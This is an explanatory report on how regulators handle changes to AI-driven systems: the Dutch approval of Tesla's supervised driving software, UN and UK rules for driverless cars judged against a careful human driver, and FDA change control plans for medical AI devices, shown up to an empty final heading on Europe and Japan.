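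On 3 November 2026 RDW announced that it had approved lowering the maximum speed offset from 50% to 10%. Tesla had requested the changes, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The offset now returns to zero each time the driver starts the car, and other speed-related functions are off by default, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The changes go out as a software update to cars with the company's HW4 computer.

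RDW writes that it "assessed and approved" the changes. According to IT之家, RDW found that the changes would not harm the system's operation or the car's driving and would have no unexpected effects. The original approval still applied under the same conditions, so RDW did not need to amend it. RDW informed the nine other member states that had recognised the approval.

RDW examined a change in how fast a car may drive, agreed to it and left the approval as it was. This seems reasonable, because an offset of 10% lies within the range that RDW had already accepted. An increase from 10% to 50% would have been harder to accept without changing the approval, although an engineer would edit the same setting. Even a restriction can have drawbacks. If the car misreads a 100 km/h road as a 50 km/h one, the old maximum would have let it drive at 75 km/h, while the new one holds it to 55 km/h unless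 the driver intervenes.

How the offset fits the rules is less clear. The original text of Regulation 171 forbids systems that let the driver set a default offset above the detected speed limit. UNECE has since amended the regulation, and the exemptions under Article 39 may cover the feature, but RDW did not mention it in its explanations of April and June. Because the offset returns to zero at each start, drivers at least have to choose it again for every trip.

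RDW approved further restrictions on 16 November. San Vicente (2026) reports in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* that drivers must now keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

### A new network with the same functions

A change to the speed margin is easy to assess because anyone can compare the old and new values. Suppose instead that Tesla retrains the network on another year of driving data. The car still keeps its lane, turns at junctions and parks, within the same speed ranges and under the same conditions, so the table of features stays the same. But the car may behave differently at any junction in the country.

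RDW's explanations of April and June contain no rule for this case. The closest thing to one comes from an interview with Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, RDW's general manager of type approvals, in Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). Reuters reports that, unlike with the American version, Tesla must check any significant software update with RDW in advance. This is stricter than letting the manufacturer decide whether an update affects the approval, but it does not define "significant", and Tesla has to make at least the initial judgement.

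RDW approved version 2026.3.6, according to The Next Web (2026). The day before the approval was announced, Elon Musk described a forthcoming version 15, built on a model with ten times as many parameters as its predecessor. It would be hard to call that replacement insignificant, even if its functions were identical, but a modest round of retraining is harder to classify.

The regulations can be read in opposite ways. On a strict reading, the manufacturer cannot assume that earlier test results cover a retrained network, so each retraining needs at least some new tests and probably an extension of the approval. A lenient reading relies on the definition of a vehicle type, under which the type has not changed if the system's characteristics and design are the same. The manufacturer then has nothing to notify.

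The strict reading is safer for a network that controls the whole car, but repeating an 18-month assessment for every release would be impractical. Repeating a fixed set of test runs on each new network before release would be a workable compromise. RDW may already require something like this privately. If so, publishing the requirement would let other authorities and carmakers see what this kind of approval covers.

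### The critics and the closed file

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, wrote to RDW six days after the approval. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked for evidence that the system improves safety beyond the emergency braking and lane-keeping that the EU already requires. It cited American research that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. It also asked how much hands-off driving slows drivers' reactions, whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other member states, and how it had assessed the risk that drivers come to rely on the system too much over weeks or months.

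RDW's June explanation answers part of this. It describes the monitoring, the range of test conditions and the use of European data, but gives no figures for reaction times and does not mention night driving or long-term overreliance.

Finnish officials had similar concerns about control of the car. To take over, a driver whose hands are off the wheel must first get hold of it, perhaps while it is turning, and the system may react faster than the driver can follow. Traficom still viewed the system positively overall and observed that it often makes safer decisions than a human.

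Reuters was investigating Tesla's evidence, and its doubts reached the Dutch parliament in June. MP De Hoop urged Infrastructure Minister Vincent Karremans to consult ETSC. Dutch News' *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* reports that Karremans refused because doing so would cast doubt on a system that RDW had tested independently, and he did not want to make the process political. But he said he would consider sharing RDW's research with parliament. RDW denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

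*Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October, experts who had examined Tesla's methodology for Reuters said the company's own study gave no evidence for its claim that the system saves lives. This is a serious criticism of Tesla's advertising, but it is less serious for the approval. RDW had to establish that the system is at least as safe as the rules require, not that it saves lives, and it had its own tests as well as Tesla's data.

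The same month, Schröder's *Tesla FSD in Europa* (2026) described internal emails that show Tesla pressuring RDW during the assessment. The emails don't prove that RDW gave way, but they make outside scrutiny of the file more important.

Outsiders can provide little scrutiny because much of the file is confidential. RDW says that it aims to be as open as the law allows, but that it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval. Before the approval, it also said that it does not normally comment on applications. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their designs, but the test scenarios and pass marks could probably be published without revealing how the network works. Without them, nobody outside RDW and the other authorities involved can judge whether a later version would still pass.

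### The vote in Brussels

The Dutch approval is provisional. Other member states may recognise it on their own roads, and by early November ten countries, including the Netherlands, had cleared the system. EU-wide approval requires a vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where national representatives advise the European Commission. At least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour.

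The committee had been expected to vote in October. Speeding became one of the main obstacles, with Sweden and France among the countries that had concerns. Germany's transport ministry then agreed with Tesla on a margin of 10%, and Tesla offered to change the name, which the ministry considered misleading. Germany and Italy now support approval. The November update therefore resulted partly from political bargaining.

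ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) said on 1 December that the committee might hold the vote at its meeting on 15 December. ETSC objects to the procedure as well as the product. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) criticised the prospect of an unelected committee deciding in private to allow hands-off driving in cities on the basis of one national approval.

If the Commission authorises the approval, it must also adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the adapted rules. If the Commission refuses, Article 39 requires RDW to revoke the provisional approval six months later.

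### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers do not need government approval before they sell a car. They certify for themselves that it meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. Tesla can therefore give American drivers a new version of FSD without first showing it to NHTSA. Tesla can also correct faults faster this way, but the public encounters new ones before NHTSA does.

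NHTSA has been investigating whether FSD fails to detect when glare or something else impairs its cameras, and whether it breaks traffic laws, for example by ignoring red lights. In a letter, ETSC asked RDW how it had taken these investigations into account. Six days earlier, in its April statement, RDW had warned against comparing the American and European systems because European cars use different software versions with different functions.

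This is a fair point, but it applies to good results as well as bad ones, so Tesla cannot simply count its American mileage as evidence for the European version. If results from one version do not automatically hold for another on sale at the same time, RDW also needs a reason to assume that its tests of version 2026.3.6 hold for the versions that replace it in Europe.

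## Driverless cars judged against a competent human driver

The Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance relies on a person to watch the road and correct the software's mistakes. A driverless car has no one to do this, so regulators have to decide how well the software must drive by itself. The UN and the UK both require it to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A driving examiner applies a similar standard to a learner, but with driverless cars the authorities are still approving a vehicle.

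### Two UN texts with different dates

WP.29, the UNECE forum where governments negotiate international vehicle rules, voted on 24 June 2026 for two texts on automated driving with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea. Countries that apply the regulation will recognise one another's type approvals, as Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains. Global Technical Regulation No 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States and China. Each country decides whether and how to turn this template into national law.

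Regulation 185 is still a draft in early December 2026 and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. According to the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the treaty's members have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation is adopted and takes effect the same day. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules should enter into force in roughly one month, which is incorrect for Regulation 185.

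The global regulation needed no such waiting period because the vote itself established it, according to the session report in *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows these negotiations. Twelve parties voted in favour, including the EU, China and the United States, and three abstained. Regulation 185 therefore looks unlikely to draw enough objections to stop it.

China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead collecting comments on new voluntary guidance until July 2027.

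### What the manufacturer has to show

Neither text contains a driving test with a pass mark. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the texts rely less on strict tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and monitoring of cars in use.

A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find, reduce and monitor risks over a product's life. An auditor might ask who can stop a software release, what happens to an engineer's report of a near miss, and how the company makes sure a camera supplier meets its safety requirements. The audit does not measure how the car drives.

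The safety case is a structured argument about the driving system itself, in which the manufacturer makes claims about safety and supports them with reasoning and evidence. For example, the manufacturer might claim that the car will not hit cyclists when it turns right, and argue that the sensors detect a cyclist early enough for the car to stop from its turning speed. The evidence would then include detection rates, braking measurements and records of test drives.

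Each claim applies only within the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to drive. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city, at up to 60 km/h and without snow. The manufacturer must describe these limits and show what the car does when it reaches them, for instance if it starts snowing halfway through a trip.

Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A simulator can run thousands of versions of a child stepping out from behind a van, while a track test can repeat a few of them with a real car and a dummy. Public roads produce situations that the engineers didn't think of. Simulated results are useful only if the simulator resembles reality, so the manufacturer also has to show that the simulator is credible, for example by checking that simulated and real cars brake in the same distance.

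The authority reviews all this and can run its own tests. Two American organizations disagree about that review in their comments on the draft global regulation. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, wants independent experts to assess safety cases, because otherwise the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, opposes review before sale in the United States and argues that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in such depth. If the Alliance is right about capacity, even a legally required review by an authority could become the formality that Consumer Reports fears.

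Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly and wider trends periodically. The cars must also store data about what the system was doing. The Alliance objects that the draft's injury threshold, "medical attention", could include someone getting a bandage from a pharmacy. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include distance driven, because crash rates can't be calculated without it. That matters after an update, when the number of cars running the new version may grow every week.

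Crashes are so rare that a worse version of the driving software might be on the road for months before this is clear from crash figures. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), examines earlier warning signs using SHRP2, a dataset of ordinary American motorists that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and one based on the time left before a collision reached 0.832. Because the data come from human drivers, these measures may work less well for software that makes different mistakes.

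### Defining the competent and careful driver

The competent and careful driver is hypothetical, so nobody can measure how that driver performs. The Alliance complains that the draft gives no baseline and no method for showing equivalence. Consumer Reports makes much the same complaint, although it wants stricter rules. NHTSA has acknowledged that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards do not yet exist.

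For now, the Alliance would rather rely on the draft's other general standard, the absence of unreasonable risk, but someone still has to decide which risks are unreasonable. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles, defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition also uses a human driver as the benchmark, but it doesn't require that driver to be careful.

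Negotiators are writing a guidance document to help authorities apply the UN rules. The proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves the method to the manufacturer, which must explain how it defines the competent driver and how it has allowed for differences between countries. The manufacturer can combine methods, and the authority should not presume that any method is better than the others. The example methods are either comparisons with a reference driver or assessments of behaviour. The wording also calls for care in selecting and interpreting data about groups of real drivers.

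A reference driver can be a mathematical model. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 27 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A model driver who reacts after 0.75 seconds and then brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared stops in about 23 metres. One who brakes equally hard but reacts after 1.5 seconds needs about 34 metres and hits the pedestrian at roughly 36 km/h. A driverless car that hits the pedestrian at 20 km/h does worse than the first model driver and better than the second. Both reaction times are plausible for a person, depending on how alert the manufacturer assumes a careful driver to be.

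A manufacturer that uses accident statistics doesn't have to invent a hypothetical driver, but it does have to choose which real drivers to count. If people in a city have four injury crashes per million kilometres overall, but three when they are sober, rested and paying attention, a system with 3.5 would be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. Police also never hear about many minor crashes by human drivers, while a driverless car can log almost every contact, so a simple comparison may make the software look worse than it is.

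Assessing behaviour means checking whether the car does what a careful driver would do, such as slowing down beside parked cars where a child might run out. Experts have to decide which behaviours to check and how much each one matters. This method can identify a reckless system that has been lucky so far, but good behaviour does not prove that a system has few crashes.

Letting manufacturers use different methods is reasonable while the science is unsettled, but a company could choose the method that suits its results, or switch to an easier reference driver when a new version performs worse. Authorities could prevent this by requiring the manufacturer to set its definition of the reference driver before testing and keep it for later versions, or to report results under both definitions if it changes. The working group wants WP.29 to adopt the guidance in March 2027, which may be after Regulation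 185 takes effect.

### Retraining and learning on the road

Regulation 185 provides for the approval of motor vehicles "with regard to their Automated Driving Systems". The approval covers a type of vehicle, as with Tesla. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles define a type and identify its software in much the same way as the rules for driver assistance, and they leave the same room for argument about retraining.

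According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a UN working paper on AI in vehicles, regulated safety systems do not train themselves incrementally on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and verify again, and which needs a new assessment before release as an update under Regulation 156. The paper describes how regulated systems work and has no legal force of its own. This model excludes continual learning in each car, but a fleet can still send its recordings to the company, which trains one new network and distributes it to every car.

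It is less clear which new versions need another decision from the authority. Negotiators have listed "system updates and thresholds", along with end-to-end systems, as topics for a second phase of work. The new group first meets on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. By then, authorities may have been approving vehicles under Regulation 185 for almost two years.

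The safety case could help in the meantime, because it connects each claim to the evidence for it. When the developer retrains the part that recognises cyclists, engineers can see which claims depend on the old detection tests and repeat those tests. The braking measurements remain valid if the brakes and the software that controls them have not changed. Tracing claims this way is more informative than asking whether the vehicle still belongs to the same type.

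In an end-to-end system like Tesla's, however, retraining may invalidate most of the evidence about driving behaviour at once. In October 2026, Japan submitted a paper listing problems with such systems: it is hard to see how they reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposes that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments.

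Proposals for handling updates differ mainly in how much they would leave to the company. The AAMVA (2026), whose members run driver licensing and vehicle registration in North America, asks NHTSA to clarify how manufacturers should manage changes to the software or to the conditions in which it operates. It also suggests periodic audits or renewal of parts of the safety management system, instead of a single initial review. The Alliance warns that extensive documentation could slow improvements, and it does not want small changes to the operational design domain to require full recertification.

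The Netherlands has gone furthest, proposing in October an audited "AI management system" that would cover a company's data, training, testing and change control, so that each model update would not need a new approval. The Dutch vehicle authority currently requires Tesla to check significant updates with it in advance. Under the proposal, the company would have to do much of this checking through its own procedures.

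### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers Great Britain, makes the ability to drive a condition of approval. Its central "self-driving test" is a legal definition, not a practical exam. A vehicle satisfies the test if its maker designed a feature to let it travel autonomously and the vehicle can do so safely and legally in the places and circumstances for which the feature is intended. A vehicle travels autonomously only when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A system that needs constant supervision, such as Tesla's in the Netherlands, would not qualify.

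The Act defines travelling safely as travelling to an acceptably safe standard, and travelling legally as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Ministers must explain, in a statement of safety principles, how to judge this. In writing the principles, they must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for the use of these vehicles to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

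A driverless car could meet the first aim without meeting the second. For example, a robotaxi might drive as safely as a careful motorist but attract most of its passengers from buses, which are safer still.

British law has long used almost the same words for human drivers. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, motorists commit careless driving if they fall below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and falling far below it can amount to dangerous driving. Courts apply this standard to a particular piece of driving after the event, using witnesses and perhaps a video. They have never had to decide in advance whether a driver will meet it over the next hundred million kilometres, so their judgements will help more with assessing individual manoeuvres than with setting an acceptable crash rate.

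An authorisation under the Act specifies the self-driving features and where and when they may be used. It also names an authorised self-driving entity, normally the manufacturer or software developer. This company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and it is responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to satisfy the self-driving test. If an update makes the car drive unacceptably badly, the company is in breach even if it classified the update correctly and kept perfect records.

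The government can demand information, impose penalties, and vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. It could, for example, restrict a feature to dry weather after a series of crashes in the rain. While the feature is driving, a person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for most offences arising from how the car drives. For journeys with nobody in that seat, the Act provides for licensed operators to oversee the vehicles. The FAA objected to treating software as a pilot on the grounds that responsibility belongs to the developer. Britain also makes the developer responsible, but it judges the software by a driver's standard.

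Most of this is not yet in operation. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024 but left much of the detail to later regulations and the statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the principles in summer 2025, and on the wider regulatory framework from December 2025 to March 2026. The government announced in June 2025 that it plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. It also brought forward small commercial pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services to spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme. A permit allows a specific service to run and does not replace the authorisation that a self-driving car will eventually need.

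### How close this comes to a driving licence

The British system is closer to competence certification than Regulation 185, because the legal duty is to keep driving well, whatever software the car runs. Regulation 185 also uses a competence as its standard, and its monitoring requirements continue after approval, but the approval is for a vehicle type. Under both systems, the evidence about driving comes from particular versions of the software, so a British company that releases a new network still can't rely on last year's results to know whether it passes the self-driving test.

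A proper licence would also need an examination that the authority could repeat. The draft global regulation partly provides for one with its concept of "behavioral competency", but the Alliance points out that it gives no assessment method and does not define pass or fail. NHTSA plans a chapter on behavioural competencies in its new guidance. The public would probably support an examination. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for driverless cars and another 20% somewhat supported one. Such a test would be a sensible minimum for every new version, although a car that sees a pedestrian may still misjudge what the pedestrian will do.

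Like a machine pilot, a driving system depends on particular sensors and controls, so its licence could not move freely from one model of car to another. In October 2026 the UK government and its Vehicle Certification Agency presented a paper with initial ideas for approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and window glass. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this could avoid repeating the same assessment for each type of vehicle. But the paper warns that some requirements are hard to divide between the system and the car, that suppliers might withhold information from carmakers, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. It proposes that validation still take place in vehicles.

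## Approving changes to medical software in advance

Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA can agree to changes in a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The authorities that approve cars and aircraft usually consider a change after the manufacturer has designed it.

### Why manufacturers kept their models locked

Most medical AI in the United States reaches the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. High-risk devices need premarket approval instead, which requires direct evidence that they are safe and effective. A device that has no predicate but isn't high-risk can go through De Novo classification.

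The manufacturer of a 510(k) device must make a new submission for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" and for any major change in the device's intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, which need a supplementary application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. The FDA expects manufacturers to judge for themselves whether a change crosses the threshold. If it doesn't, they record it in their own files.

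"Affect" covers improvements as well as harm, so a mammography model may need a new submission because retraining helped it find more cancers. A company that retrained its model every three months could face four submissions a year, each with its own test data and wait.

According to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026, and manufacturers generally lock the models once the devices are on the market.

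### What section 515C allows

In December 2022 Congress added section 515C (*§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a manufacturer can change a medical device without a new submission if the change is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared. The section applies to all medical devices, including those without software.

The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it later. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

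The FDA had accepted such a plan before this law existed. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance along with a plan for later changes to its algorithms. The software helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart.

The FDA published final guidance on plans for changes to AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 with the same basic structure. The guidance isn't binding, and a company may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

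### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A change might improve performance by retraining on new data of the same kind, make the software work with more scanners, or adapt it to a group of patients for whom there was too little data before. "Improve the model" would be too vague. The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to update the device.

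The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, and test and release each update. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who train the model. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, which makes a gradual loss of performance over repeated updates easier to notice.

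The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change and how the tests deal with those risks. It must also cover the combined effects of the changes. For example, retraining a model to recognise fainter signs of disease might be harmless on the original scanner but produce many false alarms on a newly added scanner with noisier images.

### A retrained classifier passes, then fails

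Suppose a company sells a classifier that flags CT scans with signs of bleeding in the brain, so that a radiologist reads them first. Its plan allows retraining on new scans from the same types of patient and scanner. The company has set aside 400 test scans with bleeding and 1,000 without.

To pass under the protocol, the classifier must flag at least 88% of bleeds (sensitivity) and leave unflagged at least 90% of scans without bleeding (specificity). Because a classifier can score well on a sample by chance, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for each measure must reach the threshold.

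The first retrained version flags 372 of the 400 bleeds, a sensitivity of 93%, with a confidence interval from 90.1% to 95.1%. It wrongly flags 80 of the other 1,000 scans, a specificity of 92%, with a confidence interval that starts at 90.2%. It passes both tests. The company files the results, updates the instructions, tells its customers and releases the new version without the FDA checking the results first.

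The next version raises 40 false alarms, half as many as before, but it flags only 360 of the bleeds. That is 90%, with an interval from 86.7% to 92.6%, so the company can't rule out a true sensitivity below 88%. It has to record the failure and hold the version back. Some radiologists might accept a few more missed bleeds in return for half the false alarms. The company can make that case to the FDA in a new submission, but it can't make that trade on its own under the plan.

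After a failure like this, a manufacturer will be tempted to adjust the model and run the test again. If it tries often enough on the same 400 scans, a version may pass by luck, or the developers may learn which scans cause trouble. The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this. It allows a repeat test if an investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan, for instance because some image files were damaged. The manufacturer runs this investigation itself, so it should record every attempt and keep the records for inspectors to check later.

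### What the FDA authorises

The FDA treats an authorised plan as one of the device's technological characteristics. The authorisation letter gives the plan's title and version number. Before signing the letter, the FDA has to reach a decision on the device that covers every modification in the plan. If the FDA and the manufacturer can't agree on the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and still get the device authorised.

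The approval therefore covers one version of the software and a set of planned changes. It also depends on the manufacturer, because the manufacturer will do the testing. The FDA must refuse a plan for a high-risk device if the manufacturer's production does not meet quality-system rules. For a 510(k) device, it can withhold clearance if the manufacturer's record of breaking those rules suggests a serious risk to health. The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot relied much more heavily on the manufacturer.

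If a manufacturer breaks its own plan, the device would generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA could seek to seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

A company must follow its protocol even if the changed software tests well. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company has permission to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular condition. It retrains and retests the model, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer) from the one in its protocol. It therefore needs a new submission, even though its plan listed the change. Under a pure competence certificate, only the model's results would matter.

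A company usually has to make a new submission to change the plan too. The FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) explains that it must also make one to add a plan to a device already on sale. An authorised plan applies to the version of the device that the FDA authorised it with, so if the company makes a significant change outside the plan, it must have the plan authorised again along with the changed device.

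### The limit of intended use

Every planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also generally wants the device to stay within its "indications for use", the conditions and patients for which the manufacturer offers it, but may allow small extensions to these indications, such as naming another compatible device.

The FDA's examples show which changes need a new submission. In these examples, a company sells software that helps doctors assess photographs of skin lesions, and its plan covers additional smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. If tests show equivalent performance on two more phones, the company can add them without a new submission. It needs one to use a thermographic camera, because the plan does not mention that type of camera. It also needs one to offer the software directly to patients, who would use it without a doctor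 and face risks that the plan does not address.

Another example is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The manufacturer retrains it on the same images to detect a collapsed lung as well, which it does with the same sensitivity and specificity. This change still needs a new submission. Equal percentages on the two tasks do not mean equal safety, because missing a collapsed lung and missing a misplaced tube harm patients differently, and the two tasks may need different minimum scores.

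The restriction can also apply to a claim about patients for whom the device is already authorised. In a third example, a company retrains software that assists with ultrasound scans of the shoulder, and wants the label to say that it performs better in some of the children already covered. The plan did not include this claim, so the company has to apply. This requirement is reasonable because doctors rely on such claims when they decide how far to trust a device, and the FDA has not agreed how the company should prove this one.

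### Updates that happen automatically or at one hospital

A plan can include continual learning, and the FDA says it will consider such plans case by case. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go and discuss their plans with the agency before applying.

A plan can also allow different changes in different places. The manufacturer then has to explain which local conditions justify a change, and should use the labelling to tell users about the changes made at their site. In the successful version of the ventilator example, the company retrains the model on patients with a particular disorder, confirms the benefit under its protocol and updates the software only at the hospitals concerned.

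Both options make testing harder. A small hospital may see only a dozen patients a year with the condition, far too few to show that its own version meets a pass mark. If every hospital's model also updates itself, the manufacturer needs an automatic test that can block a bad update at each hospital. In the brain-bleed example, one company tested one file against 1,400 scans. Repeating this for 300 hospitals every week would take far more work, which may be one reason locked models remain the norm.

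### Which version a competitor may copy

The 510(k) procedure depends on comparisons between devices, so plans create another problem. If company A's device has changed five times under its plan and company B uses it as the predicate for its own device, B could be comparing its device with a version the FDA has never examined.

Section 515C prevents a chain of equivalence claims from relying on versions that only their manufacturers have tested. According to the U.S. Code, only the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan, may serve as a predicate. This is close to the fixed reference that some aviation authorities want for modified aircraft.

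The reference version can change later, however. If company A makes a new submission for another reason and the FDA clears the device with its five earlier changes included, that version becomes an eligible predicate. The company has to summarise the changes, and the FDA needs to understand how the device now performs, but the agency does not intend to review again whether each change made under the plan was adequate. A mistake in the company's own testing could therefore go undetected in the new reference version unless it shows up in the device's overall performance.

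### A real update to a lung scan classifier

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that the manufacturer IMVARIA made to its device Fibresolve under an authorised plan. Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024. IMVARIA staff co-wrote the paper.

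Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The system combines the two networks' outputs, or uses version 1 if any of the extra information is missing. This is a much bigger change than retraining the same network on more scans, so plans can evidently cover substantial redesigns.

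The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. To pass, version 2 had to show a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. It also had to be non-inferior to version 1 with a margin of 10 percentage points, meaning the test had to rule out a loss of 10 points or more on either measure.

Version 1 found 34 of the 83 cases and version 2 found 37, so sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points, well inside the margin, to a gain of 9.1. Version 2 therefore passed, although the results do not establish that it is better. On the thin-slice scans the device is intended for, version 2 found 23 of 40 cases, one more than version 1.

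The margin was generous, since a loss of 10 points for a device that finds 41% of cases would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find. The company derived the margin from the uncertainty in version 1's results, a common statistical approach, but patients might reasonably want a limit based on how much harm a missed diagnosis does.

The company had validated version 1 on the same 300 patients. Reusing them makes the comparison precise, because both versions are tested on identical cases. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that none of the patients were in the training data, and acknowledge that this was not a new, independent validation. The original cases were collected between 2005 and 2018, and the test would not reveal any change in patients or scanners since then.

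They argue for the plan on the grounds that a comparison on stored scans is far more efficient than a new clinical study for every revision, and that under the old rules such an improvement could take years to reach patients. The measured gain from this update was so small that the time saved probably matters less than the precedent, since a later version with a larger gain could use the same route.

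### Few devices have a plan

Manufacturers have been slow to use the new option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share in a different sample, with plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. If both counts are right, 28 of the 43 plans from all three years came from 2024, which would be surprising because the FDA did not finalise its guidance until that December. The two studies may have defined a plan differently,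 but in both the great majority of devices had none.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a missed opportunity and conclude that unidentified barriers remain. They found that companies with different levels of experience had got plans authorised, so inexperience is probably not the main barrier. One likely obstacle is that a company must describe its next few updates, with tests and pass marks, while still seeking authorisation for the first version. Companies with older devices also need a new submission just to add a plan, which is worthwhile only if they expect to make several changes under it.

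### What doctors and patients can find out

The FDA recommends that public documents summarise a device's planned changes, the testing and performance requirements they must meet, and how users will learn about the changes. Companies can leave out trade secrets. After an update, the labelling should describe the change and the device's current performance.

Public reporting is reasonably good but incomplete. According to Eglovitch, 90% of the plans had a public list of modifications and 83% had a public description of the protocol, but only 72% covered all four elements that the researchers looked for. A doctor using a device from the other 28% can't find out everything the FDA recommends disclosing.

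Users may also not notice an update. Among the devices with a published plan for notifying users, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 33% used a notice in the software. A radiologist who has worked with a program for two years has little reason to reread its manual. If the new version flags more scans than the old one, she may wrongly conclude that her patients have changed.

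There is much less evidence about performance after release. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor updated devices, and suggests they consider when they would return to an earlier version. Its database of adverse events is of limited help because, as *AEGIS* points out, a gradual decline in accuracy is not a reportable event. A doctor may report a single missed tumour that injures a patient, but nobody is likely to report that a program's sensitivity has fallen from 93% to 90% over a year. The Fibresolve study used stored scans, so it can't show how version 2 performs in clinics either.

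### Europe and Japan

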